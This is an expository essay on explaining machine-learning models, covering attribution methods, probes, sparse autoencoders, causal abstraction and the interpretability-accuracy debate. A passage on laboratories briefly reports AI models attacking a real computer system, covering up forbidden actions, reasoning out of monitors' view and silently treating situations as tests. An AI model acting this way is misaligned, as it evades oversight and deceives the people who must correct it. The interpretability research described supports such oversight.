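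LIME can distinguish the two loan models if its neighbourhood is narrow enough. If the distant point $(0,0)$ gets almost no weight, the linear fit assigns each feature nearly 1 under AND and nearly 0 under OR, which matches the result of removing one feature. If all four points get equal weight, both models again get 0.5 per feature. The explanation therefore depends on $\sigma$, which the user picks. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP replaces that choice with a fixed set of weights under which a LIME-style regression yields exactly the Shapley values. The exact formula needs $2^d$ values of $v$, more than a million for 20 features, so Kernel SHAP estimates the result from a sample of them.

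### Following the slope

For neural networks, an approach that requires less computation is to use the gradient $\partial F/\partial x_i$, which measures how fast the output $F$ changes as feature $i$ moves slightly away from its present value. A computer can calculate it for all features at once. Because the gradient only measures the effect of tiny changes, it can miss a feature's larger effect. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) demonstrates this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. If $x$ is income in units of 40,000 dollars, an applicant who earns 80,000 is on the flat part, where the gradient is zero. Income therefore appears irrelevant, although it raised her score from 0 to 1.

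Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

For the high earner, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, an average of 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives income its full credit of 1. In general, the values add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. Each value therefore measures how much a feature contributed to the change in output as all features moved together, at the same relative pace, from the baseline to their actual values. In practice, a computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at points along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5 per cent of the integral, and used up to 1,000 for a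 translation system. Users can check the approximation by comparing the sum of the values with $F(x) - F(x')$.

Integrated gradients also fail to distinguish the loan models. If AND is written as $x_1x_2$ and OR as $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$, both give 0.5 per feature from the baseline $(0,0)$. In other cases the method disagrees with SHAP. For a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give all the credit to the input that equals 1, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

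The developers of both methods justified them with uniqueness proofs that later needed repair. Lundberg and Lee claimed that three properties single out Shapley values. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found a counterexample. For the product of three features, a rule that always adds them in the same order satisfies all three properties but gives all the credit to the last feature. Ruling it out requires a further condition, that features with identical roles get identical credit. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers had found counterexamples to the original claims for integrated gradients, and prove four new results to replace those claims. None of these theorems determines which baseline a user should choose.

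### What it means for a feature to be absent

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows how much depends on the choice of baseline. From the baseline $(0,0)$, integrated gradients split the credit for the AND model evenly between the two features. From $(1,0)$, they give all the credit to the second feature. Both attributions are correct, but the first compares the applicant with somebody who has neither an income nor a guarantor, and the second with somebody who already has an income.

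Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that an applicant refused by a bank may want a baseline that matches her on everything she cannot change, such as age, so that the explanation attributes the decision only to features she can control. But a poorly chosen baseline can hide features the model uses. A black image is a common baseline for photographs, and since the formula multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, every black pixel gets an attribution of zero. An explanation of a goldfinch photograph would therefore leave out the bird's black wings even if the network relied on them.

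Absence also causes trouble when features go together. Suppose that in the bank's records, everyone with a steady income also has a guarantor, and everyone without one has none. Training then settles the output at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ and nowhere else. Let $a$ be the network's output for an applicant with income only, and $b$ its output for one with a guarantor only. The Shapley value of income is

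$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(a - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - b) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + a - b)$$

This can be anything from 0 to 1, depending on $a$ and $b$. Both are the network's predictions for people unlike any in its training data, so the attribution measures how the network extrapolates.

*ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes that Kernel SHAP by default fills in an absent feature with values drawn from the training data, ignoring the features that are present. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) warns that mixing columns in this way can produce impossible combinations, such as retired children and people who finished school before they were born.

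In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) measured how often standard Shapley values go wrong on artificial data where the right explanation was known. Each case had 20 features. In normal cases all 20 were noisy readings of the same hidden value, and in outliers the first five pointed the other way. A detector identified every outlier, so a correct explanation should have given those five features the largest values. Standard Shapley values failed to do so for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. They are calculated by mixing features from different cases, which had itself created outliers.

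Frye and colleagues prefer to draw the absent features from cases that resemble the present ones, so that $v(S)$ becomes the average output among inputs that share the values in $S$. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with such an average, then assumed independent features to make it easier to compute. This average has a drawback: a feature the model ignores can receive credit because it is correlated with one the model uses. If the bank's network uses only income, then $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, and the standard calculation correctly gives income 1 and the guarantor 0. The conditional calculation gives both features equal credit, because in the records the income can be inferred from the guarantor. If half the people in the records have an income, each feature gets 0.25. Sundararajan and Najmi saw this in a linear model of diabetes, where seven of the ten features had no weight but still received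 credit.

Frye and colleagues see an advantage in the same behaviour. They retrained an income classifier so that its output hardly depended on the column for sex, yet its predictions stayed the same on 98.5 per cent of the data. The standard Shapley value for sex dropped to zero, while the conditional value barely changed. The conditional value would help an auditor looking for discrimination, because it shows that the model still behaves as if it used sex, but it would mislead an engineer who wants to know which columns the model uses. The conditional method also has to estimate which inputs resemble each other, which introduces errors. Madsen and colleagues instead train a model with blanked-out inputs, but that approach can't explain a model that is already finished.

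### Reading information and using it

Attribution methods assign credit to inputs. A probe looks at activations, the numbers that units inside a network produce for a given input. To find out whether a language model's middle layers contain information about refusing harmful requests, a researcher collects prompts that the model refused and prompts that it answered, records the activations $a$ at one layer for each, and trains a small classifier on them, often a linear one:

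$$\hat{p}(\text{refusal}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot a + b)}}$$

If the probe does well on new prompts, a classifier of this kind can predict refusal from that layer's activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) stress in *Position* that this is a correlation. It does not show that the layer computes the refusal or that later layers use the information. An earlier part of the model might influence both the activations and the refusal.

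A probe can find information inside a model that doesn't affect the model's output. Suppose a bird classifier has two internal units, one for a yellow belly and one for a branch in the background, and its score is $4h_{\text{belly}} + 0h_{\text{branch}}$. A probe can detect branches perfectly from the second unit, even though that unit has no effect on the score.

Testing for use requires an intervention. In ablation, the researcher runs the model, overwrites an activation with zero or with its average value, and lets the remaining layers finish the computation. In patching, the replacement comes from another run: record the activation on a prompt that the model refused, insert it while the model processes a prompt that it would otherwise answer, and see whether it now refuses. Joshi and colleagues write the comparison as one between

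$$p(y) \quad \text{and} \quad p\big(y \mid \text{do}(h := \tilde{h})\big)$$

where $y$ is the behaviour, $h$ the activation and $\tilde{h}$ its replacement. The "do" marks an outside change, as opposed to an observation that $h$ happened to have that value. In the bird classifier, setting the branch unit to zero changes nothing, and setting the belly unit to zero removes up to four points.

A positive result shows that this change alters the model's behaviour on the prompts tested. According to Joshi and colleagues, it does not prove that the researcher has found the only mechanism behind refusal, or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Negative results can also mislead. If either of two units is enough to trigger a refusal, as in the OR model, ablating one alone has no effect, so both seem irrelevant when tested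 separately. Setting an activation to zero may also give the later layers a value unlike any they saw in training, just as a retired child would be unlike any applicant the loan model saw. Patching reduces that risk because the inserted value comes from a real run, though its combination with the other activations can still be new.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only look for properties that somebody has thought of and labelled. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network, trained on the first one's activations, that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In a common version,

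$$h = \max(0,\, Wa + b), \qquad \hat{a} = c + \sum_k h_k d_k, \qquad \text{minimise } \|a - \hat{a}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_k h_k$$

where $a$ is the original activation vector and $h_k$ is the strength of feature $k$. Each $d_k$ is a direction of length 1 in the dictionary, and $\hat{a}$ is the reconstruction. The squared term rewards accuracy, and the term with $\lambda$ charges for every feature in use, which pushes most of the strengths to zero. The original model stays unchanged throughout.

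A dictionary with the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ can reproduce the activation vector $(3, 4)$ by using the first two directions with strengths 3 and 4, for a penalty of $7\lambda$. It can also use the third direction alone with strength 5, for a penalty of $5\lambda$. Training therefore favours using the third direction alone, even if the model's later layers use the two coordinates separately and never use their combination.

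Researchers then name the features, usually by looking at the texts that activate each one most strongly. A language model can write the description, which is scored by how accurately it predicts where the feature will appear in new text. According to Joshi and colleagues, that score supports a claim about when the feature is active but doesn't establish its causal role. A sparse autoencoder by itself only identifies short combinations of recurring patterns that can rebuild the activations. Researchers have to intervene again to learn whether the model uses a pattern, for instance by subtracting $h_k d_k$ from the activations and running the rest of the model.

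### The case for explaining afterwards

The practical advantage of all these methods is that they can explain a model without retraining it or relabeling its data. LIME and Kernel SHAP require only submitting inputs and recording outputs, so they work on any type of model. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that this lets people compare very different models on the same terms. Gradients, probes and sparse autoencoders require access to a network's internals, which the company that runs the network has but an outside auditor may not.

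Explanations have also exposed faults that people had missed. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, so that it recognised wolves by the snow behind them. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and then showed the same pictures again with LIME explanations. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. Seeing the pictures a second time may account for part of the change.

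The strongest argument for post-hoc methods is that they can reveal things nobody listed in advance, whereas a concept bottleneck model covers only the concepts its designers chose. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given target. They noticed that several atoms in one molecule had identical attributions despite being bonded to different neighbours. They traced this to the network's architecture, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so atoms of the same type with the same numbers of bonds always contributed equally. The attributions only had to be good enough to raise suspicion, because the researchers could confirm the flaw by examining the architecture.

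## Can an explanation of a black box be faithful?

A rejected loan applicant needs any reason the bank gives her to be right, but she cannot check it against the network's architecture the way the researchers did with the molecule network. Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations of black boxes are too unreliable for decisions like this one, and that banks and courts should use inherently interpretable models instead.

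### Rudin's argument

Rudin's case can be set out in four steps:

1. An explanation that was completely faithful to a model would equal the model, so nobody would need the original.
2. Any separate explanation must therefore be wrong about the model for some inputs.
3. A user cannot tell for which inputs it is wrong.
4. People should therefore not rely on the explanation, or on the black box behind it, when a decision has serious consequences.

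Rudin gives the example of an explanation model that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time. Suppose a bank uses the black box to refuse 1,000 loan applicants and the explanation model to give each of them a reason. If the two models agree as often on refusals as on approvals, about 100 of these applicants get their reasons from a model that predicts approval for them, and none of the 1,000 knows whether she is in that group.

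The other 900 may have been misinformed too, because two models can produce the same output for different reasons. Most models that predict rearrest use age and criminal history but not race. Race is correlated with both in all the datasets Rudin has used, so an explanation model could use race to predict many of the outputs fairly well, and would then present a defendant's race as the reason. Rudin suspects that this happened with COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that race mattered even after allowing for age and criminal history, and claimed that COMPAS depends on race. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and a linear model that misrepresents the effect of age can make race look important when it isn't. Outsiders cannot determine whether COMPAS depends on race because its formula is secret.

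Rudin would call such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. Such summaries can still be useful, for example to an auditor, who may well want to know that scores differ by race, whatever the cause. But they will mislead a judge who takes them for the model's actual reasoning.

### A simpler description can be exactly true

Rudin claims that a perfect explanation would equal the model. This is true of explanations that try to reproduce all of the model's outputs, but a description can be accurate but incomplete. For example, "This model does not use income" is true of the three loan rules, though it isn't enough information to decide a loan.

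Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, turn this reply into mathematics. They ask when a simple algorithm is a "faithful simplification" of a neural network. Each variable in the algorithm must correspond to a group of units in the network, and changing those units must have the same effect as making the corresponding change in the algorithm. One of their examples is a tiny network with three hidden units that finds the larger of two positive numbers:

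$$y_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \quad y_2 = \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1), \quad y_3 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad z = \tfrac{1}{2}(y_1 + y_2 + y_3)$$

For the inputs 3 and 5, the hidden units are 0, 2 and 8, and the output is 5. Someone might describe the network in either of two ways:

- **Comparison:** it checks which number is larger and outputs that number.
- **Gap:** it adds the gap between the numbers to their sum and halves the result.

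Both descriptions give the right output for every pair of inputs, but an interchange intervention, a form of patching, can distinguish them. If we run the network on 9 and 2, where $y_1 = 7$ and $y_2 = 0$, and copy those two values into the run on 3 and 5, the output becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}(7 + 0 + 8) = 7.5$. Under the comparison description, the copied values mean "the first number is larger", so the output should be 3. Under the gap description, the gap is now 7, so the output should be $\tfrac{1}{2}(8 + 7) = 7.5$, which matches the network's output. Geiger and colleagues derive the comparison description from this network to illustrate their method, but the calculation shows that this description holds only for changes to the inputs.

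The gap description is simpler than the network because it merges two units into one quantity and leaves out which of them was active. It still predicts the output exactly for any values the two units can take. A faithful explanation therefore does not have to be identical to the model, so Rudin's first step is not true in general.

Causal abstraction can also apply to networks with learned weights. Geiger and colleagues consider a task with two pairs of shapes, where the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. Inspecting a trained network's weights does not reveal how it solves the task. A computer search found a rotation of one layer's coordinates under which the network implements the obvious algorithm, which compares the shapes within each pair and then compares the two results.

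### What causal abstraction leaves open

Larger networks seldom match a short algorithm exactly, so researchers measure how close the match is. One common score is the proportion of interchange interventions for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. This score depends on which interventions the researchers try, and averaging can recreate the problem of the 90 per cent explanation. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a model that adds two whole numbers and a simplification that handles only multiples of ten. If the simplification rounds both numbers down before adding them, it matches the rounded true sum for 55 per cent of pairs and is off by 10 for the rest. Its average error is 4.5, although no single pair has that error.

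The framework also covers methods that don't use a model's internals. Geiger and colleagues treat LIME as an approximate abstraction with only two variables, the input and the output. A good score then shows that the explanation predicts the model's behaviour, but not how the model produces it. ProPublica's linear model could have scored well by this measure even if COMPAS never used race.

Someone also has to think of the right algorithm before it can be tested. A researcher who considered only the comparison description would have learned that it was wrong without learning which description was right. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) note in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that there is no systematic way to choose which algorithms to test. An exact description of a large network might also be too long to read.

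### Many explanations of one network

More than one explanation of the same network may pass the test. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. A person could compute this as "at least one is on, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The network was small enough for the researchers to search its possible explanations almost exhaustively.

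They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR when the rest is removed, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then asked which logic gate, such as AND or OR, each unit in a circuit could represent, and found an average of 536 consistent readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in all. Working in the other direction, they started with just two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where interchange interventions matched one of them perfectly. They found 159 such matches, including some for each algorithm.

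Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of readings, but only up to about four gates. The researchers could not search a large network in full, but they found 3,209 perfect circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

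These networks are tiny compared with a language model, and a network trained on varied data may allow fewer rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales needs to show why. They also point out that the interchange score is a weaker test than full causal abstraction, which has to account for every unit the explanation leaves out. Some of the rival explanations might fail that stricter test.

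How much the choice between rival explanations matters depends on their use. If two explanations predict the same effects for every change an applicant could make, either serves her equally well. The choice matters more to an engineer who wants to disable a behaviour, because the explanations locate it in different units. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the general point with iron filings. A magnetised filing looks and weighs the same as an ordinary one, but a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, experiments on a network narrow its explanations down to a group that those experiments cannot distinguish, and a new kind of intervention may distinguish between them.

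### Attributions that fail simple tests

Most users of post-hoc explanation never run interchange interventions. They look at feature attributions, and some attribution methods have failed much easier tests. For photographs, attributions are usually shown as a saliency map, which highlights the pixels with the highest values. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer. This destroys what the network learned, so a map that depends on the learning should change. Plain gradients and a method called Grad-CAM passed this test. Guided backpropagation, then popular for its sharp maps, produced nearly the same map after the upper layers were randomized. In a second test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels. Maps from integrated gradients still showed the shape of a handwritten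 digit, partly because the formula multiplies by the input.

These are old tests of old networks, and passing them proves little, because a map can change with the weights and still be misleading. But they show how easily people mistake a clear outline of the object for evidence about the model. Rudin gives a related example: the maps for one photograph of a dog look essentially the same for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". A map shows which parts of the image the network uses but not how it uses them. Researchers often print only the map for the correct label, so readers don't see that the wrong label would have produced the same map.

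Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It applies to methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the output and a baseline. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then so is its attribution. For model classes as flexible as neural networks, no test based on attributions from these methods can do better than random guessing, in the worst case, at determining how the output responds to small changes in a feature.

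An example with one feature shows why. Suppose a bank's score depends only on income, and that it is 0.2 at the baseline income and 0.7 at the applicant's. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference between the two scores, 0.5. The attribution is 0.5 whether the score is rising, level or falling at her present income, so she can't learn from it whether a pay rise would help. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

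The theorems concern the worst model in a flexible class, so a particular trained network may behave better. As a practical alternative, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding what question needs an answer, then querying the model repeatedly to answer it. The applicant's question takes only one query, with a higher income on the form, but she needs the bank to run it for her.

### Can a user tell when an explanation is wrong?

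A person with free access to a model can test an explanation by changing the input and running the model again. Rudin's claim that users cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful is therefore too strong for engineers, though it fits most applicants and defendants. Comparing several explanation methods would be a simpler check, but the methods often disagree. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP, on four datasets of tables, text and images. The methods often disagreed about which features mattered most, their order, and the direction of their effects. The researchers also interviewed 25 data scientists, most of whom had met such disagreements in their own work. They had no principled way to resolve them and relied on rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method.

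The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. A gradient and a Shapley value measure different things, and LIME with a narrow neighbourhood could distinguish the AND and OR loan models where SHAP could not. But an applicant who receives one list of reasons won't know that another method would have produced a different list, and a bank could choose whichever looks best.

Specialists who study a network's internals also use scores that can be high for explanations that capture very little. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, to check what a sparse autoencoder recovered. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, four leading designs each reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. Three of them found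 only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, which strictly limits how many features may be active for each input, found 43 per cent, and it recovered almost all of them when all features were equally common.

The researchers then turned to real language models, whose true features are unknown. They compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions that had a crucial part fixed at random values or held close to them. One version had random dictionary directions, another had random rules for when each feature is active, and a third could adjust its directions only within a limited angle of a random start.

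| Measure | Partly random versions | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variation reproduced | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well text descriptions predict activity | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The version with adjustable directions is less random than it sounds, because its directions could turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves plenty of room to learn in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions. The results show that none of these four scores is enough to establish that the model really uses a feature, but they don't prove that the features of trained sparse autoencoders are meaningless. The result for the edit score is the most surprising, because that score is based on interventions.

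### Trust without explanation

Rudin concludes that if we can't trust the explanation, we can't trust the black box. That follows only if the explanation was the sole reason to trust the model, and writers on medicine have pointed to another reason, which is evidence that it works. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that they still don't fully understand lithium. Trials and experience showed that the drugs helped. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, share Rudin's doubts about post-hoc explanation of individual decisions, but they recommend validating the black box thoroughly, including on patients from other hospitals.

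The comparison with drugs is strong when validation means a trial in which doctors act on the model's recommendations and researchers compare what happens to the patients, but much weaker when it means accuracy on past records. The pneumonia model that predicted a low risk of death for asthma patients would have looked accurate on the hospital's records, since those patients had died less often. Anyone who could read the model would have noticed the strange rule about asthma before a patient came to harm.

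Rudin also objects that a doctor or judge often knows something that is not in the database, such as an unusual circumstance of the crime, and has to combine it with the model's score, which is hard without knowing what the score already includes. A validation trial could show that the combination works well on average, but it would not help the judge adjust the score for one defendant. If Rudin is right that people don't have to choose between accuracy and a readable model, they also have less reason to accept a black box at all.

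### Where the laboratories stand

Companies that build large language models have no equally capable interpretable model to switch to, so in practice they need to know how imperfect explanations can be useful. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, long aimed to understand its networks completely by breaking them into interpretable parts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the company's interpretability team has moved away from this goal and towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and safety staff have more urgent questions, such as why a model attacked a real computer system or tried to cover up a forbidden action.

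Lindsey's other reason is that reading what a model writes is becoming a less reliable way to supervise it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Written reasoning also may not be faithful, since Madsen and colleagues note that it can contain a plausible reason unconnected to the computation behind the answer.

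The team has had more success translating internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation vector into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from that description alone. Training rewards only the accuracy of the rebuilt vector, so it doesn't directly require the text to be faithful. The two copies could settle on wording that lets them rebuild the vector but misleads a human reader. The descriptions were still useful in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, where researchers used them to find cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. The researchers confirmed these findings with other methods. Anthropic now bases some of its working monitors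 on tools of this kind, though according to Lindsey they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring the results. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda proposes testing the work on tasks that researchers can try on today's models. Joshi and colleagues welcome the emphasis on results but think it incomplete, because success on a test task does not show when the same method will work elsewhere. To show that, they argue, researchers still need to state their causal claim and the evidence for it.

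Some researchers still expect full understanding to be possible. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata (2026) argues that the field turned to sparse autoencoders because it misread its early evidence. Almost none of the units in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network, seemed to have a clear meaning. Cammarata reports that ordinary improvements to the architecture, without changes to its size or training data, make 99 to 100 per cent of the units in that layer easy to interpret. If this holds for language models, as Cammarata believes, researchers could study a network's own units, which by definition take part in the computation, and would not need a second model that might misrepresent them. They would still have to show, by intervening, that each unit's label correctly describes what the unit does.

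## Does interpretability cost accuracy?

People who say that interpretability costs accuracy may mean any of three things:

1. A restricted class of models cannot contain a better model than a larger class that includes it.
2. In practice, interpretable models make more mistakes than black boxes.
3. The extra mistakes matter for the decision at hand.

The claim about classes is mathematically true, but it doesn't imply either of the other two, which depend on the data and on how people use the model.

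### Why a larger class can lose

Let $L(f)$ be the error rate of model $f$ on all the cases it could meet, and $\hat{L}(f)$ its error rate on the training data. If every model in a readable class $\mathcal{F}_1$ also belongs to a larger class $\mathcal{F}_2$, then

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}_2} L(f) \;\le\; \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} L(f)$$

A bank can't search for the lowest $L$ because it has no data on its future applicants. It searches for a low $\hat{L}$ instead, and a large class contains many models that fit the training data by luck. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (Rudin and Carlson, 2019) gives the example of a model that prices a house by looking up the most similar house in its records. It is perfect on houses already sold, since each one's closest match is itself, but pricing a house still on the market is much harder.

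They also state a standard bound on how far luck can mislead. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model $f$ in a finite class $\mathcal{F}$ satisfies

$$L(f) \le \hat{L}(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{F}| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of models in the class and $n$ is the number of training cases. Take 1,000 past loans and $\delta = 0.05$. For a class of 10,000 rule lists the last term is about 8 percentage points, and for a class of $10^{100}$ models it is about 34. The larger class would have to cut the training error by 26 points to earn a better guarantee. With a million loans the two terms shrink to 0.2 and 1.1 points, and the larger class needs only a small improvement.

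The bound shows why training may not find a better model even when the class contains one. It doesn't prove that simple models perform better on small datasets, because it describes the worst case, and large networks usually do far better than such bounds suggest.

### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Rudin calls it a myth that there is "necessarily" a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages and debts. Rudin argues that once analysts have prepared such data well, there is often no significant difference in performance between much simpler classifiers, such as rule lists, and complex ones, such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees. Changing an algorithm's settings can affect performance more than switching to another algorithm.

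Rudin mainly criticises a chart that DARPA, the US military's research agency, published in its 2016 call for proposals for a programme on explainable AI. The chart places learning methods along a smooth curve, with the most accurate ones the hardest to explain. It is not based on data, and its axes have no units. Rudin adds that a fair version would be hard to draw, because comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a neural network from 2018 would mostly measure 34 years of progress. The chart also seems to assume a fixed dataset, whereas analysts normally look at their results, find problems in the data and try again.

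Rudin saw the value of this cycle in a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid. The data included free-text repair tickets, accounting records of cables going back to the 1890s, and results from a new programme of manhole inspections. On any fixed version of the dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved accuracy much more, because this exposed errors in the dataset and false assumptions about how the data were generated. The most accurate models the team found were sparse, with meaningful features that it had developed over several rounds.

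A second case is a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, in which entrants had to build a black box to predict default and then explain the model. Rudin's team entered an additive model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports that interpretable models did as well on these data as black boxes with explanations.

Both cases come from Rudin's own projects, as does the short rule list that matched COMPAS in accuracy. They refute the claim that interpretability necessarily reduces accuracy, but they don't establish how often interpretable models are as accurate as black boxes. Rudin warns that researchers tend to publish on datasets where their new method performs best, and to tune it more carefully than the methods they compare it with. This makes complex methods look better than they are, though advocates of simple methods face the same temptation.

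*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older survey of evidence in which the statistician David Hand showed that simple models often achieve more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of much more complex ones on a well-known collection of datasets. The remaining gap may still mean substantially more mistakes. Suppose that always guessing the most common answer is wrong 40 per cent of the time and the best model is wrong 10 per cent of the time. A simple model that achieves 90 per cent of this improvement is wrong 13 per cent of the time, so it makes 30 per cent more mistakes than the best one.

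### The Rashomon argument

Rudin also offers a general reason to expect accurate interpretable models. The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that many different models often describe the same data about equally well, and called this the Rashomon effect after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set of a class $\mathcal{F}$ as

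$$R(\mathcal{F}, \theta) = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta \,\}$$

where $\hat{f}$ is the model with the lowest training error and $\theta$ is the margin that counts as nearly equal. If $\theta = 0.01$, the set contains every model whose error is within one percentage point of the best. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models in the class that belong to this set. If the set is large, the argument goes, at least one of its members is probably simple.

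The argument is easiest to follow if we treat the simple models as a random sample of the whole class. When a fraction $r$ of all models are good, the chance that $m$ randomly chosen models are all bad is about $(1-r)^m$. If 1 per cent are good, a sample of 526 has about a 1 in 200 chance of missing them all. If 0.1 per cent are good, the sample needs about 5,150 models to reach the same odds. Semenova and colleagues use figures like these for a class of 100,000 models, but they admit that the example is artificial, since nobody chooses interpretable models at random.

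Their more realistic version needs two assumptions. The simple models must be spread well enough through the larger class that every good complex model has a simple one within some distance $\delta$. The loss, which measures the error, must also be smooth, so that two models at distance $\delta$ differ in loss by at most $K\delta$ for some constant $K$. A simple model close to the best complex one then satisfies

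$$\hat{L}(f_{\text{simple}}) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + K\delta$$

and belongs to the Rashomon set whenever $K\delta \le \theta$. A large and varied set helps because a simple model need not resemble the very best network. It only has to resemble one of the many good ones.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption about spread, which can be false. For example, if heavy debt is dangerous only for people on low incomes, no additive model closely approximates an accurate one. Semenova and colleagues say that most of their conditions are hard to check in practice. They suggest an indirect test: if several very different algorithms perform about equally well on a dataset, the Rashomon set is probably large, and the demanding search for an interpretable model is worth trying. The test requires only standard software, though the search may still fail.

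### Why noise helps simple models

Large Rashomon sets seem to be common for data about people. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, trace this to noise in the outcomes. Whether a released prisoner is arrested again depends partly on chance events, such as finding a job, that no database records. They describe a path in four steps:

1. Noise makes the measured error of any model vary more from sample to sample.
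2. Models that look good in training therefore do worse on new data.
3. Analysts notice this when they test on held-out data, and switch to a simpler class of models.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models is nearly as good as the best one.

A small calculation shows how noise also narrows the gap between models. Suppose that chance reverses each outcome with probability $\rho$, where $\rho < \tfrac{1}{2}$. A model with error $L$ then has error

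$$L(1-\rho) + (1-L)\rho = \rho + (1-2\rho)L$$

If a network is wrong 10 per cent of the time and a rule list 13 per cent, noise that randomly reverses one outcome in five raises their error rates to 26 and 27.8 per cent. The network's advantage falls from 3 points to 1.8, so with a margin of 2 points the rule list joins the Rashomon set.

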